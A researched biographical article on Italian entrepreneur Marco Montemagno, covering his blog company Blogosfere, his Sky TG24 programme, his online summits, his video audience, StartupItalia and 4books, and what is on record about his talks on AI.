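# Marco Montemagno: Italian internet entrepreneur, video communicator and commentator on AI

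## Who is Marco Montemagno, and what did he do before online video?

Marco Montemagno, known to his audience as "Monty", is an Italian internet entrepreneur, broadcaster and author. Most Italians who recognise him know him from his online videos about business, technology and, more recently, artificial intelligence. In his earlier career, which ran until about the start of 2013, he headed a blog publishing company, presented a television programme about the internet, and hosted technology conferences.

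Much of the published information about Montemagno's career before online video comes from speaker agencies, which book people to talk at corporate events. Their biographies are written to sell him as a speaker. They are part of his personal brand, the public reputation a person builds deliberately to win work or customers, and CSA Celebrity Speakers' *Marco Montemagno* lists personal branding among the subjects he speaks on. The biographies may still be accurate, and company documents support some of their claims, but two that agree may not be independent sources. Promotivate's *Marco Montemagno* and his profile on Clarity.fm, a site that sells business advice, share whole sentences almost word for word, so they probably derive from one text. The biographies can also be out of date. CSA Celebrity Speakers' English page still describes him as hosting a weekly television show, although its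 list of books runs to 2021.

### Blogosfere

The older, Spanish version of CSA Celebrity Speakers' *Marco Montemagno* dates from when he still ran his blog company. In it, the agency credits him with some of Italy's most successful websites of the previous ten years, without naming any. It also lists him as a teaching assistant at the Università Cattolica in Milan, teaching the theory and technique of online communication in the faculty of arts and philosophy. Later agency biographies omit the university, which is a little odd for sales copy, though the post may just have been short.

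The same sheet describes him as an expert on internet law, especially copyright and file sharing, who had advised companies and the Italian government. CSA Celebrity Speakers named no ministry and gave no date for the government work. The publications listed on the sheet are consistent with this expertise: *Web Elections* and *P2P Manifesto* from 2005 (P2P, or peer-to-peer, lets users swap files directly) and *Internet and Political Online Campaigns* from 2006.

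The company Blogosfere started in October 2005. It was a blog network, which publishes many blogs on separate subjects and sells advertising across all of them. A network chose its subjects first and then found somebody to write about each. Most Italian blogs of the period did not belong to one. vincos.it, an Italian blog on social media, sorted the country's blogs by type and found 1,448 personal blogs and 194 that belonged to networks such as Blogosfere and its rival Blogo. Italians borrowed the word "nanopublishing" for the business. Salvelli used it in *new blog in the emotyblog network* when he contrasted these two networks with Bloggers.it, a community that gave some 25,000 members a place to write.

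The commercial reasoning was roughly that advertisers know what interests the readers of a motorcycle blog, but the blog has too few readers for a large advertiser to bother with. A company with a hundred specialist blogs can offer all of them in a single deal, or only the ones about engines. Silicon Republic described a later, more automated version at Mokono, a German network where advertisers could reach many blogs through one access point and buy social ads, video promotion or product reviews, which provided part of the bloggers' income.

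Blog networks earned little money. Blogo took in €870,000 in 2007, double the year before, and expected €1.2 million in 2008, according to Andrews in *Italian Blog Net Blogo.it Sells Majority To Community Operator Dada*. Its 2007 revenue came to about 16 cents for each of its 5.4 million monthly visitors. Blogosfere's revenue is harder to determine because the publisher that invested in it announced the network's traffic but not its income.

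That publisher was the group behind Il Sole 24 Ore, Italy's main business newspaper. Il Sole 24 ORE Group's *Il Sole 24 ORE acquires 30% in Blogosfere* (2007) reports that the network had more than 150 blogs, each supervised by an expert in its field, and more than a million unique visitors. Montemagno, called "Mark" in the English text, appears as chief executive and promises that the bloggers will keep their independence. The stake followed an increase in Blogosfere's capital, which suggests that the newspaper's money went into the company and not to its founders. The Spanish sheet calls Montemagno "founder" and the later biographies call him "co-founder", but none of them names anyone else, so it is unclear who the other founders were.

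Two months earlier, the local newspaper VareseNews had announced Blogosfere's city blog, "Milano 2.0", in *La nuova tecnologia al servizio dei cittadini* (2007). The company's writers were to walk around Milan with cameras and ask people what worked and what didn't. Residents could send in their own material, and the staff promised to publish what they collected, on anything from exhibitions and shopping to traffic, pollution and neglect. Montemagno's television work also drew on the idea that ordinary people with cameras could do part of a reporter's job.

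Il Sole 24 ORE Group and VareseNews both called Blogosfere Italy's largest network of professional blogs. This may well have been true by number of blogs, but probably not by readership, at least not for long. Andrews reported in 2008, using figures from the audience-measurement firm Nielsen, that Blogo was the country's most popular blog network. Montemagno later said in an agency's *Interview with Marco Montemagno* that he had built an editorial network with more than three million monthly visitors. Traffic could have tripled after June 2007, but the three million figure is his own.

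### Who bought it, and for how much

At some point after June 2007, the newspaper group 24 ORE raised its holding in Blogosfere from 30% to 80%. It sold the whole 80% for €1.6 million in January 2010. 24 ORE Group's *BoD approves results as at and for the year ended 31 December* (2010) reports the sale but does not name the buyer. Agency biographies say that Blogosfere was acquired by Populis, a Dublin company, formerly GoAdv, that produced web articles in bulk. Silicon Republic was listing Blogosfere among Populis's brands by 2011, so Populis was very probably the January 2010 buyer, or else bought from that buyer soon afterwards.

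The newspaper group received €1.6 million for its 80% stake, which valued the whole of Blogosfere at €2 million. The remaining 20% would have been worth about €400,000 on the same terms, and Montemagno may have been among its holders. He may have done better or worse when the group built up its majority, but the group did not disclose those terms in either announcement. The biographies say briefly that an entrepreneur built a company and a larger one acquired it. They leave out that a newspaper publisher owned most of the company by the time it was sold.

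It was also a poor moment to sell. 24 ORE Group had just lost €52.6 million in a year when its advertising revenue fell from €244.6 million to €187.6 million, and it was closing loss-making businesses and cutting about 200 jobs. This financial trouble seems a likely reason for selling Blogosfere, though the group did not give it as one.

Blogosfere is easy to confuse with Blogo, which has a similar history and whose chief executive was also called Marco (Marco Magnocavallo). In 2008 the Italian online publisher Dada paid €1.6 million, the same figure, for a further 40% of Blogo's parent company, which brought its share to 70%. The price included a premium for control. Populis (2011) announced that it was buying Blogo from Dada for €6 million. The €6 million sometimes given as the price of "the Italian blog network that Populis bought" is therefore Blogo's price, three times the value that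 the 2010 sale implied for Blogosfere.

### Reporter Diffuso

While he ran Blogosfere, Montemagno presented *Reporter Diffuso* on Sky TG24, the Italian rolling-news channel. The title means something like "the reporter is everywhere". Some of his English biographies refer to Sky TG24 as "Sky News" or "Sky News Italy", which makes it sound like the British channel.

The programme dealt with the internet, blogs and the news. According to *Marco Montemagno*, a British agency's profile, he curated and hosted it on Saturday mornings for seven years, but the profile doesn't say which years. The Spanish sheet has it on air while he was still chief executive of Blogosfere. It was also on air in 2010 or later, because Il Post, an online newspaper that began publishing that year, ran a short notice, *reporter diffuso*, telling readers that its editor would be on the programme that Saturday and Sunday.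 If seven years is right, the programme must have begun in the 2000s and ended in the 2010s.

Less is on record about its format. Montemagno mentions 21-minute live programmes in *Interview with Marco Montemagno*. In a testimonial published by the agency Promotivate, Emilio Carelli, a former director of Sky TG24, credits him with being the first to explain the internet on television for so long, and with bringing citizen journalism into the channel's news. Carelli calls the programme *Io reporter* ("I, reporter"), however, which may be a slip, an earlier title or a separate strand of the channel's output. The testimonial is not neutral evidence, because the agency selected it, but Carelli had run the channel and was in a position to know that Montemagno worked there.

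The larger claims about the programme are less well supported. The British agency's *Marco Montemagno* describes him "interviewing thousands of leaders and innovators" before "millions of viewers every Saturday morning", and two other agency texts and the Clarity.fm profile repeat this. None of them gives audience figures. Even without a break, a weekly programme would have reached only 364 editions in seven years, so two thousand guests would have meant five or six in each 21-minute edition. Montemagno also speaks of thousands of guests, but he counts interviews on conference stages as well as those on television. The agencies seem to have attributed his career total to the programme.

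Montemagno says in *Interview with Marco Montemagno* that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, was a guest on the programme. He also says he interviewed Steve Ballmer, then the head of Microsoft, on stage in front of 1,500 people, and Al Gore, the former US vice-president, live on television with questions from the audience, while fending off a physical attack by "a fanatic". These interviews are plausible, and the details are specific enough to check. But Promotivate and Clarity.fm repeat his account in nearly the same words, so they add no evidence. The Ballmer interview has a little circumstantial support from Mario D'Erba, an Oracle sales executive, who wrote in a testimonial that he had worked with Montemagno over five years, first while at Microsoft. D'Erba does not mention Ballmer. The editor of Il Post is the only guest documented by a source other than these.

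### Conferences, and the question of Blogfest

Montemagno's third line of work was public speaking. One account of it comes from Roberdan1 (2007), a blogger on a Microsoft site who had nothing to sell. In December 2007 the blogger was watching a video of Montemagno's talk at that year's IAB Forum, an online-advertising conference. The talk was about internet myths and the opportunities of "Web 2.0", the term then used for sites whose content comes from users. The blogger wasn't sure where the talk was heading but trusted "Marco" to get there.

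Montemagno later said the difficulty was that Italian audiences did not care about technology and did not want to change their habits. He spoke to diners waiting for their food in castles, nursing-home residents and sixteen-year-olds at their desks. On one three-and-a-half-hour train journey, he moved through eleven carriages, giving ten-minute pitches to six people at a time. He began using props. He put table-tennis tables on the stage, handed out rings so that people could "marry" the internet, and wired up an audience with sensors so that together they worked as one joystick. In another testimonial that Promotivate prints, Garr Reynolds, who wrote *Presentation Zen*, called him the most dynamic and unconventional presenter he had seen.

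Promotivate lists him as a host at TechCrunch Europe, LeWeb in Paris, the Social Media World Forum in London and IDCEE in Kiev. On the same page, Amanda Lorenzani, the organiser of TechCrunch Italy, vouches for him, which supports the TechCrunch listing, or at least his work at an Italian event under that brand.

The agency also has a list of events that he created or helped to create:

- Social Media Week Italy, as founding organiser, with more than 500 events, 500 speakers and 80,000 visitors over three editions
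- Codice Internet, a touring show about technology in the theatres of Italian cities
- Al Gore Meets Bloggers, with 600 bloggers live on television
- Startup Train, which put 1,000 start-up founders on a high-speed train

The attendance figures come from the agency. For Social Media Week, they average about 160 visitors and one speaker per event, which is believable for a festival of small meetings. The Gore event was probably the occasion of the television interview that Montemagno describes, and the train may be the one where he gave his pitches.

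This list does not include Blogfest, although people sometimes name Montemagno as its founder. Blogfest was an annual gathering of Italian bloggers at Riva del Garda, with panels, table-football tournaments and the Macchianera awards for the best Italian sites. VareseNews' *I migliori tweeter d'Italia?* (2012) reported that Gianluca Neri, the blogger known as Macchianera, had initiated it eight years earlier. This contemporary report, from an outlet with no stake in the matter, does not mention Montemagno. The agency doesn't credit him with Blogfest either, though it was selling him as a creator of events and had every reason to list the country's best-known bloggers' festival. The credit should therefore go to Neri. Montemagno may have attended or spoken there, but neither source gives him a part in it. The mistake is easy to make because he ran a blog company and staged a large event for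 bloggers.

### Reboot Italy and the turn to online events

After Blogosfere, Montemagno founded Reboot Italy, which the British agency's *Marco Montemagno* describes as promoting new media and technologies to politicians. The venture returned to the subject of his 2005 and 2006 publications on elections and the web. Promotivate calls it his latest start-up, without using the name. Neither agency explains whether Reboot Italy sold training, campaign work, introductions to technology companies or something else, and neither names a politician who used it. It is best to treat it as a venture that existed on his own account and whose results are unknown. Even less is on record about Augmendy, a start-up that some accounts place in the same period. It appears in none of the agency biographies, even those that list his other ventures at length.

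Montemagno was still doing corporate work at the end of 2012, when D'Erba's team at Oracle hired him for a large customer event. The next year he started his own conference, the Digital Domination Summit, which took place entirely online.

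## How did he build an audience and a business from online video?

The Digital Domination Summit opened on 28 June 2013 as a free collection of short videos. More than thirty speakers contributed two to fifteen minutes each on how to "dominate" the digital world, and anyone who registered could watch the videos in any order. The headline speaker was the explorer Sir Ranulph Fiennes, who talked about how entrepreneurs can overcome adversity. Chinwag's *Digital Domination Summit* (2013), an entry on an events site for the digital industry, also lists the heads of the software company Prezi and the games company King, and the former director of digital analytics for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign.

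Promotivate's *Marco Montemagno* later described the summit as "the world's largest annual online conference". The agency gives no attendance figure, and thirty speakers is not many for an online event, so the claim is best read as promotion. In October 2013 Montemagno told FinSMEs, a start-up finance news site, that the summit had taken place "without a business model" and that he had used it to learn what worked in video. By then he had launched SuperSummit, which was meant to make money.

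### SuperSummit

SuperSummit was a platform for online summits, which are conferences held over the internet. Montemagno modelled it on Blogosfere, his blog company, which had selected experts and given each a blog. SuperSummit would select experts and have each organise one online event a year. At an event on online poker, for example, ten or fifteen good players would explain their tricks and give advice in real time. As is usual for online summits, the live video was free, but viewers needed a ticket to see the recordings and related materials. Companies could buy passes.

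Competing services already gave experts the tools to build an online course, but left them to find the students. "Promotion is a hell," Montemagno told FinSMEs, comparing it to putting a video on YouTube that nobody watches. He thought a one-off event was easier to advertise than a course, and that it would save viewers ten or twenty hours of lessons and let them hear vetted experts with different opinions.

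The timetable of the first event helps to explain why people might have paid for recordings when the main product, the live sessions, was free. According to Panorama's *SuperSummit, the Italian platform for free live streaming events*, the event ran from 4 to 29 November 2013 and offered more than 40 sessions on web marketing, none longer than an hour. That is about two sessions every working day for four weeks. Hardly anyone with a job could have watched them all live, so adding sessions gave people more reason to buy the recordings.

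Montemagno took no outside investment. He had raised money before, for Blogosfere and Augmendy, and he warned that founders who celebrate an investment are also losing some control of their company. A newspaper group had ended up with 80% of Blogosfere. He said he would be happy with an international start-up that made good money without a billion users.

He started with an audience that he called a "community" and put at 50,000 people. He did not explain whether they had registered for the June summit, joined a mailing list or just followed him on social media. If one in a hundred had bought a ticket, SuperSummit would have sold 500 tickets.

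SuperSummit continued after its first event. Panorama's *Italian virtual network SuperSummit goes global* reports an international launch with a week on public speaking, in which users could put questions to experts for two hours or more each day. By then the archive had passed 300 hours. The November event can have supplied little more than 40 of those, so SuperSummit must have staged or collected much more. Its subjects now included table tennis, space and work-life balance. It had also begun offering to run events for other businesses, which would supply the content while SuperSummit handled the web page, streaming, payments, memberships and promotion.

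Panorama called the Italian launch a "huge success" but printed no sales or viewing figures, and both of its articles read like publicity. An older page titled *Marco Montemagno*, from his British speaker agency, lists him as "Founder SuperSummit", but the agency has since removed SuperSummit from his biography. The business most likely wound down in the years after 2014, without a publicized sale.

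### Regular videos

A company can solve the promotion problem that Montemagno described in 2013 by gathering experts who each bring some followers, as SuperSummit did, or one person can build a following large enough to launch anything. Montemagno moved to the second approach. The British agency's current page, *Marco Montemagno*, says he built up his videos, podcasts, newsletters and live formats "over the past decade", which puts the start in the mid-2010s. By March 2019 he had more than a million followers, according to the Italian crowdfunding platform Mamacrowd (2019). A later biography on the book-recommendation site Read This Twice, *Marco Montemagno*, gives two million. *Who is Marco Montemagno?*, a profile by Favikon, which sells data on online personalities to advertisers, gives more than three million. None of these counts is audited, but together they show that his audience grew,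 mostly after SuperSummit.

Montemagno came late to YouTube. Lacriola (2026), in *Un cambiamento mediatico. Un approccio storico a YouTube Italia*, dates the first Italians to upload regular video series to about 2008 or 2009. By about 2014 the best known of them were public figures, and some were moving into television and cinema. Montemagno moved in the opposite direction, from a news channel to YouTube, and was a generation older than the "young boys and girls" Lacriola describes. He also covered different subjects, which Favikon lists as business, entrepreneurship, self-improvement and technology. His videos include tutorials, interviews with experts and longer treatments of a single topic.

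Montemagno could make a video simply by reading a new American business book and telling Italians what was in it. In one surviving example, from 29 April 2019, he posted a link to his "video notes and lessons learned" from *Trillion Dollar Coach*, a book about the Silicon Valley mentor Bill Campbell that had been published less than two weeks earlier. In the agency's *Interview with Marco Montemagno*, he describes his role as that of a "translator", a human bridge between what a company already knows and what it needs to know. He was talking about technology, but the description also fits the book videos.

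Favikon counted 16.4 YouTube videos a month, roughly one every other day, although it also describes him as posting daily at 8 a.m. He also makes *Il Podcast di Marco Montemagno*, on communication, business and productivity, which Favikon says has "hundreds of thousands of downloads". That figure is vague, and would be modest if it covers several years of episodes. His newsletter, with more than 200,000 subscribers, may matter more to the business because he can email every subscriber, whereas YouTube and Instagram control which followers see a post.

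### How large the audience is

Favikon's figures for the main platforms are as follows.

| Platform | Followers | Change per month | Reactions per post | Engagement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 887,000 | +2,600 | 1,200 | 0.13% |
| Instagram | 684,400 | +4,000 | 395 | 0.06% |
| TikTok | 450,400 | −391 | 642 | 0.14% |
| LinkedIn | 375,000 | +4,700 | 205 | 0.05% |
| Twitter (now X) | 67,600 | −527 | 26 | 0.04% |

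The profile carries a 2025 copyright notice, but its figures are probably from the end of 2024, which makes them a useful baseline about two years old. HypeAuditor's *The Top Channels in the Science & Technology Category in Italy*, a ranking by another audience-measurement firm, listed him with 886,400 YouTube subscribers in November 2024. The profile's figure is 600 higher, about a week's growth at the rate in the table. When the profile's figures were collected, he was growing fastest on LinkedIn and had begun to lose followers on TikTok.

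The engagement rate is the number of reactions to a typical post (likes, comments, shares) divided by the number of followers. On YouTube, 1,200 reactions from 887,000 followers is 0.135%, or about one reaction for every 740 followers. HypeAuditor counted fewer, with 626 likes and 42 comments, or 0.075%. The two firms may have sampled different videos or counted different kinds of reaction.

Views are a better guide than subscriber counts to how many people are paying attention. HypeAuditor put his at 13,900 per video, or 1.6% of his subscribers, which is low for a channel of this size. On the same list, the science channel Geopop reached 7% of its subscribers and the physiotherapy channel AlmaPhysio nearly 10%. Subscribing is free and people rarely unsubscribe, so a channel that has run for years will have many subscribers who no longer watch. Frequent posting probably also spreads views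 across more videos. Those who did watch were fairly responsive, with about one reaction for every 21 views. The 13,900 figure is also nearly three times the largest live audience Promotivate mentions, a convention of 5,000, and he could reach that many people every other day.

The five platforms in the table add up to about 2.46 million, and the newsletter brings the total to about 2.66 million, which is still short of the headline figure of three million. Favikon doesn't say where the rest come from, but the most likely source is Facebook, which is missing from its breakdown.

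The total counts accounts, not people, so someone who follows Montemagno on YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn appears in it three times. This must happen a lot, because the platforms share most of their users. Celauro, in *The Internet Is a Souk, Not a Cathedral*, reports 42 million YouTube users in Italy, 32 million on Instagram and 22 million on TikTok, which makes 96 million in a country of about 59 million. Montemagno's audience across the five platforms would be 887,000 if all his followers elsewhere also subscribed on YouTube, and 2.46 million if nobody followed him on more than one platform. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because fans who follow someone like him on every platform are fairly common.

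### StartupItalia

YouTube pays creators in proportion to their views, as Lacriola explains, so a channel with 13,900 views per video will not earn enough from advertising alone to support much of a company. An audience can be worth more to a business that has something to sell. The best-documented case of Montemagno using his audience this way is StartupItalia, an online publisher and events company for Italian start-ups.

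The financial-data site Zonebourse, in its profile *Marco Montemagno*, reports that he founded StartupItalia in 2013. This is probably wrong. Mamacrowd's *StartupItalia, the voice of Italian innovation* (2019) names David Casalini as founder and chief executive, and says Montemagno joined him in a new project that officially launched at the company's Milan conference in December 2018. Mamacrowd was selling shares in StartupItalia to the public at the time, so it had good reason to present Montemagno, the company's best-known figure, as a founder if he was one.

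Zonebourse's list of founders suggests how the mistake arose. Three of the seven people listed, Alessandro Sordi, Paolo Barberis and Jacopo Marello, are the founders of Nana Bianca, a Florence company that creates and invests in start-ups. Mamacrowd's *Nana Bianca, the ideal partner of StartupItalia* (2018) presents that firm as a partner in the new project. So at least four of the seven "founders" seem to have joined in the 2018 expansion. The three Nana Bianca founders had earlier worked together at Dada, the publisher that bought control of Blogosfere's rival Blogo.

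By late March 2019 more than 1,900 people had pledged €2.5 million for shares in StartupItalia, an average of about €1,300 each. The company had pro forma revenue of roughly €2 million in 2018 and 82 large clients. It planned to expand its video publishing, open a digital academy and build a community of start-ups and investors around a space in Milan. Mamacrowd told investors that Montemagno would contribute his experience as an entrepreneur, his digital community of more than a million followers, and his start-up 4books, which StartupItalia had recently acquired.

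### 4books

4books is a subscription service that summarises non-fiction books in short texts or recordings. Montemagno and Barberis founded it in Florence in 2017, according to Nana Bianca's *The artificial intelligence that guides your personal growth*. Other sources date it to 2018, perhaps because the app came out on 13 August of that year, according to *4books*, a page from the app-tracking firm MWM. Both men were therefore on both sides of the deal when StartupItalia acquired 4books, as founders of the start-up and partners in its buyer. Mamacrowd did not mention a price, and the deal may have been an exchange of shares.

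4books is close to what Montemagno was doing in his free videos. A team chooses a book, reads and discusses it, and writes an overview that takes about fifteen minutes to read or hear. 4books publishes in Italian, English and Spanish, adds new titles every week and offers a seven-day trial that requires payment details. On the App Store's *4books* page, access costs about $9 to $12 or about $90 to $95, evidently the monthly and yearly rates. The company also sells to employers. Esprinet's *La soluzione smart per far crescere i tuoi dipendenti ogni giorno*, a distributor's sales page, offers 4books as staff training in "soft skills", with an initial assessment, progress tracking and certificates.

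On its website, the company claims 1.5 million users worldwide, and in its App Store description it claims that more than a million people read and listen "every day". MWM estimates about 962,000 downloads in total. People can also use 4books on the web, so 1.5 million registered accounts is possible, but a million daily users, or at least a million paying ones, is not. ONE, a start-up database run by Spain's national entrepreneurship office, estimates revenue of $2.7 million in 2021 and $3.1 million in both 2022 and 2023. At $90 a year, $3.1 million would come from about 34,000 subscribers. Discounts would raise that number and corporate sales would lower it, but the paying audience is probably in the tens of thousands.

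That is still a real business, though the estimates show no growth between 2022 and 2023. 4books also took outside money, a departure from the principle Montemagno set out for SuperSummit. ONE records a funding round of €2.4 million. Seedtable's *4books*, an entry in another start-up database, lists $2.92 million from a single investor, probably the same round in dollars.

Montemagno is the public face of 4books, and its App Store description credits him with putting together the team that picks the books. Other people appear to run it day to day. Marco Calabrò has been chief operating officer since September 2018, according to The Org's *Marco Calabrò*, and is also titled co-founder, although he joined a month after the app came out. Calabrò presented Coach AI, an assistant that matches a user's question to the books, podcasts and newsletters in the 4books library and replies as a coach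 would. Nana Bianca's announcement names five members of a new board, including Sordi but not Montemagno.

### Training, books and talks

His other ventures are smaller or less well documented. He founded Up Srl, a Milan company that sells professional training and coaching. Zonebourse lists Filippo Satolli as Up's chief executive since 2022 and shows no current post for Montemagno there or at any other company. This is weak evidence, given the site's error about StartupItalia, but it is consistent with the arrangement at 4books, where Montemagno supplies the name and the audience and someone else manages the company.

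Read This Twice also credits him with founding Slashers and The Update. Slashers may take its name from "slasher", slang for a person with several occupations, as in "designer/teacher". TheUpdate appears as a heading on the 4books website, so it is probably part of that service and not a separate business. The British agency mentions neither. It lists Monty!, a digital platform for "innovation, future skills and personal growth", and Superheroes, a community and media project about entrepreneurship and creativity. These two descriptions overlap so much that it is hard to tell how the projects differ for a customer. Some of the names may have replaced earlier ones.

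The agency lists three books: *People are Media: Digital Business in the Selfie Era* (2018), *Codice Montemagno* ("The Montemagno Code", 2019) and *Tutto Montemagno* ("All Montemagno", 2021). The dates could refer to later editions. The list omits *Lavorability*, another title that circulates under his name. Judging by its subtitle, *People are Media* covers his usual subject, how to do business when anyone with a phone can publish. *Codice Montemagno* echoes the name of his earlier theatre tour about technology, *Codice Internet*, with his surname in place of "Internet".

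He also still gives talks, in Italian or English, on subjects such as innovation, digital marketing and personal branding. The agency's guide price for a company to book him in person is more than £20,000. Before the agency takes its share, one booking would bring in about as much as 300 yearly subscriptions to 4books.

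## What has he told his audience about artificial intelligence?

Montemagno gives talks about AI, but the written sources on him mostly advertise the talks without reporting his opinions. They don't record whether he expects Italians to lose their jobs to AI, how much he worries about faked content or about AI that humans can't control, or what he thinks governments should do. They also contain no dated prediction by him that could be checked against events in 2026.

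This is not evidence that he has kept quiet about AI. At the pace Favikon measured, he would have posted nearly 800 YouTube videos between the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and December 2026, and it would be surprising if none of them dealt with AI. He interviews experts and summarises other people's books, so a warning about AI in one of his videos may come from a guest or an author, and he may not share it.

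Montemagno's best-documented talk on AI was a free public event on 24 October 2024 at H-FARM, an Italian campus that combines education with start-ups, where he also met students. The campus advertised his "insights on the future of technology, business, and AI" but did not specify them in its notice. AI was therefore one of his subjects by autumn 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT came out, though he may well have taken it up much earlier. To find out whether ChatGPT prompted him to cover AI more often, one would need to count his videos by subject before and after November 2022.

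His British agency, Celebrity Speakers, now promotes his knowledge of AI. Its page *Marco Montemagno Keynote Speaker, Virtual Event Speaker* lists AI first among the subjects on which he offers companies "practical insights", followed by innovation, digital disruption and the future of work. But the page's list of speaking topics omits AI, though it includes online marketing, technology trends, start-ups and personal branding. Perhaps the agency updated the description and left an older list in place.

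He therefore has a commercial interest in the subject. Companies are more likely to pay for a talk on AI if they think AI matters to them, which gives him a reason to stress its importance. It is less clear that this would push him towards optimism or alarm, since both can draw an audience. 4books also has an AI product, Coach AI. His training company, Up, might teach AI too, but Zonebourse's *Marco Montemagno* does not mention an AI course.

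In the agency's undated *Interview with Marco Montemagno*, he discusses how companies should approach new technology. He compares understanding digital trends to learning a language, which he says can take ten years or one month depending on the system used. He has a commercial interest in this view because he sells the quick route. He was also talking about digital technology in general, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast he thinks a business can learn to use AI.
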